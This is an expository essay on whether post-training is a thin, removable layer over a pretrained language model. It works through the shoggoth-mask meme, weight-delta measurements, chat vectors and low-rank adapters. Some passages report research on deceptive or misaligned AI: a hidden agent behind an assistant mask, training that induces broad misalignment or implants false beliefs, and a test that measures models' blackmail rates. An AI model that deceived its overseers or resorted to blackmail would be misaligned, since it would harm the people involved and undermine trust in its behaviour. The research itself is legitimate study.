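# Whether post-training is a thin, separable layer over a pretrained language model

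## The mask picture and the three claims inside it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that continue a piece of text. Developers train these models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Pretraining produces the base model, and post-training produces the post-trained model, which many papers call an instruct or chat model.

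How much post-training changes a base model is still disputed. A popular cartoon shows the base model as a monster and post-training as a smiley-face mask, and it has spread the idea that post-training does very little. That idea combines three separate claims: the change is small, it could be removed, and the base model underneath works as it did before. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

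### What training changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token comes next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" should get most of the probability. To write a reply, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

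The computation in between depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They sit in a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token position in the text, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, and hands it to the next layer. LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta that comes up again below, has about 65 billion weights in 80 layers, and each activation passing between those layers is a list of 8,192 numbers. After the last layer the model turns the final activation into a score $z_t$ for each token $t$, and the scores into probabilities:

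$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and its activations are computed anew for each text. Post-training adjusts the weights, normally keeping the same network and layers. The standard recipes don't add a separate module for traits like politeness, so a mask is a slightly odd picture of post-training.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out how much a model needs to do this well. Continuing a worked multiplication requires arithmetic, and continuing a chess game requires the rules. In another example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Some of the assistant is also present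 before post-training starts. If the input is formatted as a dialogue and preceded by a few sample conversations, a base model's most likely continuation is a helpful answer, so it can serve as a crude assistant.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction task on example conversations, so that the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or another model, mark the better of two answers to the same request. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on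 the pairs. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests, and reinforces the attempts that pass.

RLHF usually comes with a brake. Developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two sets of next-token probabilities $P$ and $Q$ it is

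$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

and it is zero when the two agree. Suppose a post-trained model opens a reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, where the base model was at 50–50. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. (The order matters: with the two models swapped it comes to 0.51.) Because the brake charges for every departure, a finding that RLHF leaves the output probabilities near where they started is partly a finding about the recipe.

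Post-training has grown considerably relative to pretraining since the cartoon appeared. Lambert traces the recipes from InstructGPT in 2022, which used supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and a round of reinforcement learning, to DeepSeek R1 in 2025, which centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In that estimate, the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Compute is a poor measure of how much a model changes, since a lot of it goes into generating and grading long attempts at tasks. Still, results from 2023 concern a much lighter kind of post-training than the current one, so their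 dates matter when interpreting them.

### The drawing and the quarrel over it

A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a shapeless servant with many shifting eyes that turned on the beings who made it. On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a crude black-and-white drawing of two shoggoths. According to *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci's scholarly history of the meme, the drawing was prompted by another user's complaint that humans could not accept that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a mirror, and so had modified it to be understandable. The creature on the left is labeled "GPT-3". The one on the right, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", looks nearly the same but holds up a small smiley face on one tentacle.

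Variants soon followed, and Know Your Meme documents them. In January 2023 @repligate added a speech bubble in which the masked creature claims to do only what its creators programmed. The most widely seen version, by @anthrupad on 5 February, turns the joke into a diagram of training. Most of the monster is "unsupervised learning", meaning pretraining. A human face growing out of it is supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley is RLHF, with the note "cherry on top". The note alludes to the researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which unsupervised learning is most of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used @anthrupad's picture to explain the stages of training to a policy audience.

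People meant different things by the shoggoth drawing. According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, @TetraspaceWest wanted a recognisable shorthand for "something inhuman and incomprehensible" that RLHF had merely covered up. Kevin Roose brought the drawing to a general readership in the *New York Times* in May 2023 (the article's opening is reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?*, 2023). He reported that some researchers thought fine-tuning leaves the underlying model as weird as it was and puts a "flimsy, friendly mask" over it. Others gave the monster aims of its own. In the extreme version that Marks and colleagues describe, the shoggoth play-acts the assistant for inscrutable reasons and could one day take the mask off.

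The best-known objection is to the assumption that someone is hidden behind the mask. In March 2023, Robert_AIZI asked on the forum LessWrong: *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* Robert_AIZI compared the drawing to a shell game in which the player keeps guessing after the swindler has palmed the ball. A language model can play a friendly assistant or a shoggoth, and Robert_AIZI saw no reason to count either role as the real one. The post proposed instead that the model is "a giant pile of masks", some easier to reach than others.

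Defenders replied that the shoggoth stands for the process that takes in tokens and puts out probabilities, not for a character, so anyone who wants to see it should look at the scores rather than the words on the screen. Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, records a related answer from the writer Gwern: masks do not compute, so something beneath them has to be doing the acting. Gwern is right, but this concedes most of what Robert_AIZI was asking for. Whether the thing that computes has preferences of its own that carry over from one character to the next is a separate question. One commenter in the same thread distinguished describing a system as behaving as if it had a goal, which is easy, from claiming that it contains an internal representation of a goal, which it compares with the world and acts on. The second claim needs evidence from inside the system.

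The monster in the picture is the base model, and the text it was pretrained on is largely human. The base model is therefore a mixture of human voices, and the assistant's friendly voice comes from that same mixture. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi used the monster image in this sense in *The Economist* in June 2023. In *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023), Shalizi wrote that a language model condenses the great mass of written language on the web, so it is more like a library catalogue than an individual mind.

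The mixture idea has a more exact form. Write $c$ for a possible author or character behind a text $x$, and $y$ for the continuation. A base model then behaves roughly like

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

an average over characters, each weighted by how well it fits the text so far. On the view that Marks and colleagues label "fine-tuning = conditioning", post-training changes only the first factor. It makes some characters likelier and leaves alone how each of them would write. Imagine a base model that continues a piece of code as a careful programmer would 20% of the time and as a careless one 80% of the time. Training that moves the split to 99 and 1 transforms the product without teaching the model anything about programming. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Their own, looser model has post-training select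 and refine one character, the Assistant, and they leave open how much else is going on. At one end of their range is the masked shoggoth. At the other is what they call the operating system view, where the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. In between they place a "router", a small mechanism acquired in post-training that picks which character to show and may thereby serve an aim that no single character has.

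### A soberer relative of the mask

Five months after the drawing, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, and people often treat it as the same idea. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue text in the style of a forum quarrel, a recipe or an exam paper, and on this hypothesis alignment mostly determines which style a user gets. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and supported this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples.

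The hypothesis concerns where abilities come from. It doesn't imply that the model has a hidden character or that what it learned about format could be removed. Someone could fully accept it and still think the shoggoth picture is silly, because a base model with all the knowledge might have no self to conceal. Conversely, post-training might teach a lot of new skill and leave some alien agency intact underneath.

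Its terms are also loosely defined. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), by Raghavendra and colleagues, splits the hypothesis into separate claims, including that models get their knowledge entirely from pretraining and that post-training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities. It objects that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a change of style can help a lot, and left reasoning tasks largely unexamined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to Zhou and colleagues never having defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Critics took the hypothesis to imply that a model which already has an ability should reach its best performance after very little training. Defenders can reject that reading, in which case the two sides are arguing about different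 hypotheses.

### Three claims, and what would test them

In the original drawing, the mask is small, it sits on the end of a tentacle, and the two bodies are the same. Each of these features corresponds to a claim about real models.

The thinness claim is that post-training changes the model only a little, by some stated measure. The measure could be how far the weights moved, how many examples the change took, how far the output probabilities shifted, or how many new abilities appeared. It has to be stated because a change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a thinness claim based on the number of new abilities.

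The separability claim is that someone could remove what post-training adds, or move it to another model, without disturbing the rest. This is trivially true in one sense, because anyone with both sets of weights can compute the difference between them (the weight delta) and subtract it from the post-trained model to recover the base model exactly. The claim is interesting only in stronger forms, for example that someone could remove the refusals and keep the improved mathematics, or that adding the delta to a different base model would have the same effect.

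The preserved-core claim, the boldest of the three, is that the base model's computation still runs unchanged inside the post-trained model, and the assistant's manner is added to its result. Evidence that the post-trained model reuses the base model's parts would not establish this, because the same parts can compute something different when arranged differently.

A combination lock shows how one of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose the owner changes the last number of the combination from 7 to 8. By most measures the change is tiny, one notch on one wheel. Yet no part of the lock is "the new combination" that a locksmith could remove and fit to another lock. The old combination isn't still inside the lock either, and dialing it no longer opens the lock. The owner can set the wheel back to 7, but that resets the lock rather than removing a part from it.

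The three claims can also hold in other combinations. Engineers could feed a base model's answers through a second network of equal size that rewrites them politely. The second network would not be thin, but it could be removed easily and would leave the base model's computation unchanged. Engineers could instead train a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to a frozen weight matrix. Deleting the adapter restores the base model, so it is removable, but while active it may alter the activations in an early layer, which changes the inputs to every later layer. Even if all three claims held for a model, showing that it contains a hidden agent would take a separate argument, because the preserved core might be a text predictor with no aims.

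*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that base and post-trained models choose nearly the same tokens at most positions. This supports thinness in the outputs but is little evidence for or against the other two claims. To test whether post-training preserves the model's core, researchers have to look at activations. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

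| Evidence | Claim it mainly bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape of the weight delta | Thinness | A small change in weights can have large effects |
| Small adapters in place of full training | Thinness; separability in part | Whether the model computes as before while the adapter is on |
| Data or information needed for post-training | Thinness | Whether the change is removable |
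| KL divergence and token choices | Thinness of the outputs | How the model arrives at them |
| Later training that undoes earlier training | Separability | Whether the old model is back or a new one resembles it |
| Internal features and probes | Preserved core | Whether the model uses what the probe finds |
| Swaps of layers or activations between models | Preserved core; separability | Whether a hybrid behaves like either original |
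| Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly | Separability | Whether the spread runs through features of the base model |

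## How far post-training moves the weights

The natural place to start testing the thinness claim is the weight delta. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the full lists of weights before and after post-training, it is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Subtracting the pretrained weights from the post-trained weights of a model with 8 billion weights gives 8 billion differences, which together include everything post-training did to the network.

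### The size of the delta

By the most direct measure the delta is small. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, compared the base and instruct versions of several open models using the ratio

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{instruct}}|}{\sum |W_{\text{base}}| + \sum |W_{\text{instruct}}|}$$

which is 0 for identical models and close to 1 when one set of weights dwarfs the other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, σ is 0.016. The denominator adds up both models' weights, so the average change is about 3.2% of the average weight's size. In the other pairs they measured, σ stayed below 0.05, and larger models had smaller gaps.

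That figure combines all the stages of post-training, which change very different fractions of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from before and after individual stages. Supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged across seven algorithms and ten models. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the ten, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a base model.

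This sounds like good news for the mask picture, since a small set of changed weights might be a small part that someone could remove. But the changed weights don't sit together. Mukherjee and colleagues found them scattered through nearly every weight matrix in every layer, with the normalisation parameters as the main exception. The updates were also nearly full-rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a matrix's output, and here it averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. (Rank counts a direction however faint the change along it, so a few directions could still carry most of the effect. This matters for low-rank adapters.)

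In a further experiment, they froze every weight outside the changed set and repeated the training. The new model matched the model from the first run to within 0.0001 on every weight and scored slightly higher on a mathematics test, 72.2% against 69.8%. But identifying the set requires a full training run first. When only the random seed was changed, about 60% of the weights in the new set were also in the first, compared with 37% expected by chance.

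Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the training data. Reinforcement learning mostly uses text the model itself has produced, so the weights need little adjustment to make that text more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty, an obvious alternative explanation, made almost no difference, as 69.8% of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

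### How much of the sparsity is rounding

The main challenge to this explanation comes from how computers store weights. Most recent models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step moves a weight stored at one of those values by 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value and the stored weight doesn't change.

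Training programs usually preserve the step by adding it to a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights, then rounding the result to bfloat16 for the next run through the network. The rounded value changes once the master copy has moved more than half the gap, or 0.000061, which takes about 61 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction. If the steps keep changing direction, the rounded value may never change.

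Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each step of reinforcement learning in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, which gives the direction to move a weight, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A step changes that value immediately only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, and most steps are smaller than that at the usual learning rate of about 0.000003. In their experiments, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so reinforcement learning is more or less limited to rates at which rounding hides most steps. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

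The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are closer together than that, so a real change can go uncounted. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and found fewer unchanged weights, with 36–92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same checkpoints but kept the fixed tolerance. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, 54% of weights are unchanged under the scaled tolerance and 77% under the fixed one. For DeepCoder-1.5B, the figures are 46% and 70%. The choice of tolerance therefore determines whether about a quarter of each model's weights count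 as changed.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless think that rounding only amplifies a real effect, and a rough calculation supports them. With a step size of 0.000003, a weight near 0.02 needs only about twenty steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a similar step size, most of its weights went through thousands of steps without a visible change, so the updates to those weights must have been very small or must have largely cancelled out. Rounding can hide a single step, but something else must explain why so few weights changed over the whole run.

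They propose that the structure of the pretrained weights causes this pattern. In their account, each step of reinforcement learning changes the outputs only slightly, and within that limit the network's geometry steers the step away from the directions to which the network is most sensitive. Rounding then hides the smallest changes. As evidence, they compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they checked which weights had changed in one middle layer. About 58% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along the rows and columns of the weight matrices.

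They then tested the idea by rotating the matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, which changed individual weights but kept the model's outputs the same, and training it again. The overlap between the weights that changed in this run and in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. Strong evidence like this is rare in the field, but the test has a gap. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its weights are small, and changes to small weights are the ones that survive rounding, so the overlap would also fall to chance if rounding alone caused it. Their results on the overall shape of the matrices, which don't depend on counting individual weights, are better evidence for a bias beyond rounding.

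Sparse weight changes are weaker evidence that post-training is thin than they first seem. A stored weight that hasn't changed is still the same when the model runs in bfloat16, but the number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how widely the training updates were spread. The sparsity figures also mostly cover only the last stage of training. A typical assistant has also had supervised fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight, so its total change from the base model is not sparse.

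### Rotations and rescalings

Instead of looking at weights one at a time, researchers can ask what has happened to a whole matrix. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^{T}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the input, and the columns of $U$ are the matching directions in the output. The singular values, on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each input direction. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changes the singular values and rotates the leading directions only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both more.

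He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found more order than this suggests. In models descended from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, post-training multiplied nearly all the main singular values by about the same factor. It also turned the input and output directions of each matrix by nearly the same rotation $Q$, so that approximately

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}\,Q)\,(\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}\,Q)^{T}$$

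(The uniform factor α would register as a shift on Zhu and colleagues' measure, so the two findings are compatible.)

A study by He and Cao tested both parts of the formula. When they replaced the instruct model's singular values with rescaled ones from its base model, its score on grade-school mathematics went from 85.1% to 85.6%, and it lost about four points on each of two harder tests. Using singular values from a model with different pretraining reduced every score to zero, as did undoing the rotation on the output side of the attention matrices while keeping it on the input side. When they reconstructed the output rotation from the input rotation, the grade-school mathematics score returned to 84.5%. They conclude that post-training reorients a space of meanings that pretraining has already built.

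That would be close to the preserved-core claim, but much of the regularity may simply follow from the delta being small. A singular value can't move further than the size of the change to its matrix, so small changes keep the singular values in place. When several singular values lie close together, a slight change to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors a long way. The left and right vectors then have to rotate together, because otherwise the matrix as a whole would have changed a lot. Undoing the rotation on one side gives a matrix unlike both the base model's and the instruct model's, so the collapse to zero is expected. This doesn't make the formula wrong, but the formula could hold even for a model whose computation had changed in important ways.

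### Why a small delta can have a large effect

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs, all of size 1, and weights of about 0.02 with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, and the output is typically around 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.3. Suppose post-training then moves every weight by 0.001, which is 5% of its size.

If the moves have random signs, they also mostly cancel, and the output shifts by about 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.06. If every move has the same sign as its input, nothing cancels, and the output shifts by 4,096 × 0.001, or 4.1, which is three times the size of the original output. The measure σ is practically the same in both cases.

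Training tends to change the weights in directions that line up with the training inputs, because the gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal. On unrelated inputs, the same change has roughly the effect of random noise. So the change can be small on average and do almost nothing on most text, yet still determine how the model responds when a user asks for help with a burglary.

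The example also suggests why deltas compress so well. In 2024 James Liu and colleagues introduced BitDelta, which keeps only the sign of each number in the delta and one shared size per matrix. They briefly tune these sizes to match the original model's outputs. In the example above, the signs alone would preserve the whole shift of 4.1. Llama 2 and Mistral models of up to 70 billion weights lost little performance when compressed this way. BitDelta was designed to let a server hold one base model and many one-bit deltas, but even one bit per weight probably overstates the information that post-training adds.

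Measurements inside real models also show that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six base models with versions trained for better reasoning. The models' internal organisation stayed broadly similar after this training, and the differences were concentrated in short runs of neighbouring layers. How much a layer's organisation shifted did not correspond to how much its weights had changed.

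### Adding the delta to another model

A real test of separability is to add the delta to a different model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took Llama 2 13B and continued its pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly of Traditional Chinese. They then subtracted the original Llama 2 base weights from those of Meta's mainly English chat model and added the difference to their Chinese model:

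$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Chinese}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The resulting model answered questions and declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, although it had had no conversational training in the language. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 translated questions at 7.03 out of 10. Conventional fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples scored 6.13, and combining the two methods scored 7.37. Adding the vector cut the share of toxic continuations to about an eighth of its previous level, while fine-tuning cut it to about half. On a second Chinese model, conventional fine-tuning scored higher than the vector, 7.58 against 7.07.

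Adding half of the vector to that second model brought the score down to 4.61. On a model that already had Chinese fine-tuning, half the vector worked as well as all of it. The effect of a chat vector therefore doesn't simply scale with how much of it is added, at least on a model that has no other source of conversational skill. In other settings, scaling down can help. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) describes an experiment by Fleshman and Van Durme in which shrinking a model's own delta improved its question answering, perhaps because instruction tuning had degraded some of its pretrained knowledge.

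Later researchers moved deltas between successive versions of a model. *GIFT* (2026) traces this work from the chat vector to methods that carry post-training from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues used one such method in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, adding the delta from Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 46.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and by 15.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The resulting model surpassed Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

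This is good evidence for one form of the separability claim, because adding the delta to a model it wasn't trained on gives that model conversational behaviour. But the recipient models are closely related to the original ones, with the same architecture and, in the Chinese case, the same ancestor. These experiments also transfer the entire delta at once, so they don't show that refusals can be transferred without the rest.

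In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the base model on 2,000 new examples and added the resulting change to the instruct model. They developed this method, Shadow-FT, because ordinary fine-tuning often made instruct models worse. It raised the average score of Qwen 3 4B on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests from 68.0 to 69.4, while training the instruct model directly lowered it to 65.7. (Both results average runs that trained all the weights and runs that trained low-rank adapters.) On Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, however, direct training did slightly better. They also tried transfer in the opposite direction in a medical test. When they added a change learned on the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 instruct model to the base model, its score fell slightly, from 29.5 to 29.2.

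Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used the same arithmetic to change what a model believes. They trained models on invented documents that described false facts or unusual AI behaviour. Training a post-trained model directly on these documents had odd side effects. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. When they trained the base model instead and added the change in its weights to the post-trained model, the false belief taught by the documents was just as strong, and the Harry Potter figure was 25%.

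A change learned on an early checkpoint could also be reused on many later ones. On OLMo-3-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage, a change learned before instruction tuning worked after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The consistency of the final model's preferences was 61 before this change was applied and 63 after, whereas changes learned on post-trained checkpoints cut it to between 32 and 44. But the early change had a weaker effect on behaviour. The target trait scored 42 out of 100, compared with 57 when the final model was trained directly.

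The effects of conversational training transferred less easily. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Training the post-trained model directly produced misaligned answers 15% of the time. When they instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model, the rate was 0.13% at normal strength and 15.8% at three times that strength. The change had carried over, but the post-trained weights weakened its effect. The researchers saw this only with chat-style data, which fits the idea that such training interferes with post-training because it uses the same mechanisms in the model, while training on new facts mostly doesn't.

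Updates from reinforcement learning are even harder to combine, although their sparsity might be expected to limit interference. *Sparsity Curse* reports that standard merging methods improved a pair of models trained by supervised fine-tuning but damaged a pair trained by reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning updates were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. This is compatible with the shared footprint that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. It also shows that perpendicular updates can't always be combined without damage, even though Nutter and colleagues suggest that a similar independence explains their own success.

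The clearest sign that training stages interact comes from a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Its developers trained one version on documents describing good values before instruction tuning, and a control version on ordinary text. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the first version did so 0% of the time before instruction tuning and the control 19%. After supervised fine-tuning, Nutter and colleagues measured rates of 31.5% and 37%, so most of the benefit was lost. They then took the difference in weights between the two versions from before fine-tuning and added it to the fine-tuned control, which lowered its rate to 1.2%. If the weight changes from the two stages were independent, adding the values before or after fine-tuning would give the same result.

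## What small adapters can and cannot do

Ordinary post-training can change every weight in a model, so the resulting delta is a poor guide to how much change the task required. A more direct test is to train only a small number of parameters and see how well the model still learns. Low-rank adapters make this possible, and engineers already use them widely because they take little compute to train and little space to store.

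### How a low-rank adapter works

The method comes from Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. For a weight matrix $W$, it trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

while $W$ keeps its pretrained values. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) Suppose $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8. Then $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. An activation $x$ enters the layer as 4,096 numbers, and the frozen matrix computes $Wx$ as before. Alongside it, $A$ reduces $x$ to 8 numbers, $B$ expands those 8 into 4,096, and the layer adds the result to $Wx$. $B$ starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

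The frozen matrix $W$ has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. But the product $BA$ is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so an adapter can alter every weight in $W$, though not independently. Its contribution to the output depends on only eight numbers computed from the input and lies in at most eight directions.

These restrictions don't limit how strong the effect can be. In the earlier example of a unit with 4,096 inputs, moving each weight by 0.001 to match the sign of its input shifted the output by three times its original size. If every unit in the layer changes this way, the change to the matrix has rank 1, because it is the product of a column holding the direction in which each unit's output should move and a row holding the signs of the inputs. These 8,192 numbers are enough to produce a change larger than the original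 output of a layer with 16.8 million weights. A low-rank change has few degrees of freedom, but its effect can still be large and reach the whole network.

The idea that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom is slightly older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a short list of numbers $v$ and used a fixed random projection $P$ to spread them over all the weights:

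$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + Pv$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest $v$ that gets close to the performance of full fine-tuning, usually 90% of it. For RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, a $v$ of 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. This suggests that the models had learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, though judging whether two sentences are paraphrases is a much narrower task than acting as an assistant.

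### Where adapters match full training

Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained values in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000 and matched the quality of full fine-tuning. Later comparisons were less consistent, partly because adapters and full fine-tuning need different settings. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab compared them more carefully, training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every case. The best rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so anyone who used the same rate for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

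High-rank adapters had nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning on two post-training datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Low-rank adapters matched it at first but then improved more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the slowdown to the adapter reaching its capacity. Researchers broadly agree that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning on datasets large enough to resemble pretraining. So post-training is thin by this measure only as long as it doesn't teach too much new material.

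How well an adapter works depends on which matrices it modifies and how many examples each training step uses, as well as on the number of trained values. With about 0.25 billion trained values in each case, adapters on the attention matrices alone, which move information between token positions, did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. Using a large batch of examples in each training step also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

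Reinforcement learning needed much smaller adapters, with rank 1 matching full training on two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B because Qwen's pretraining data was known to improve its mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning had added. They then trained Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set, and the curves for different ranks and for full training were again almost identical. In both cases the models began to write longer solutions, backtrack and check their own work.

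Other results support this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which RLHF with adapters on LLaMA 7B matched or slightly beat full training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter can reproduce the accuracy of models already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Counting bits of reward

Thinking Machines Lab had expected the result for reinforcement learning, on the basis of an argument about information. In the usual methods, the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes that answer more or less likely:

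$$\text{update} = (\text{reward} - \text{average reward}) \times \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer})$$

The second factor depends only on the model and the text it has just written, so only the first carries information about what the task rewards. A right-or-wrong score provides at most about one bit per attempt. The experiment on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained values, and earlier work suggests that a network can store around 2 bits in each.

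By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and the lab predicts a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training too. At roughly one bit per token, a supervised fine-tuning example several thousand tokens long supplies several thousand bits, compared with at most one bit per attempt.

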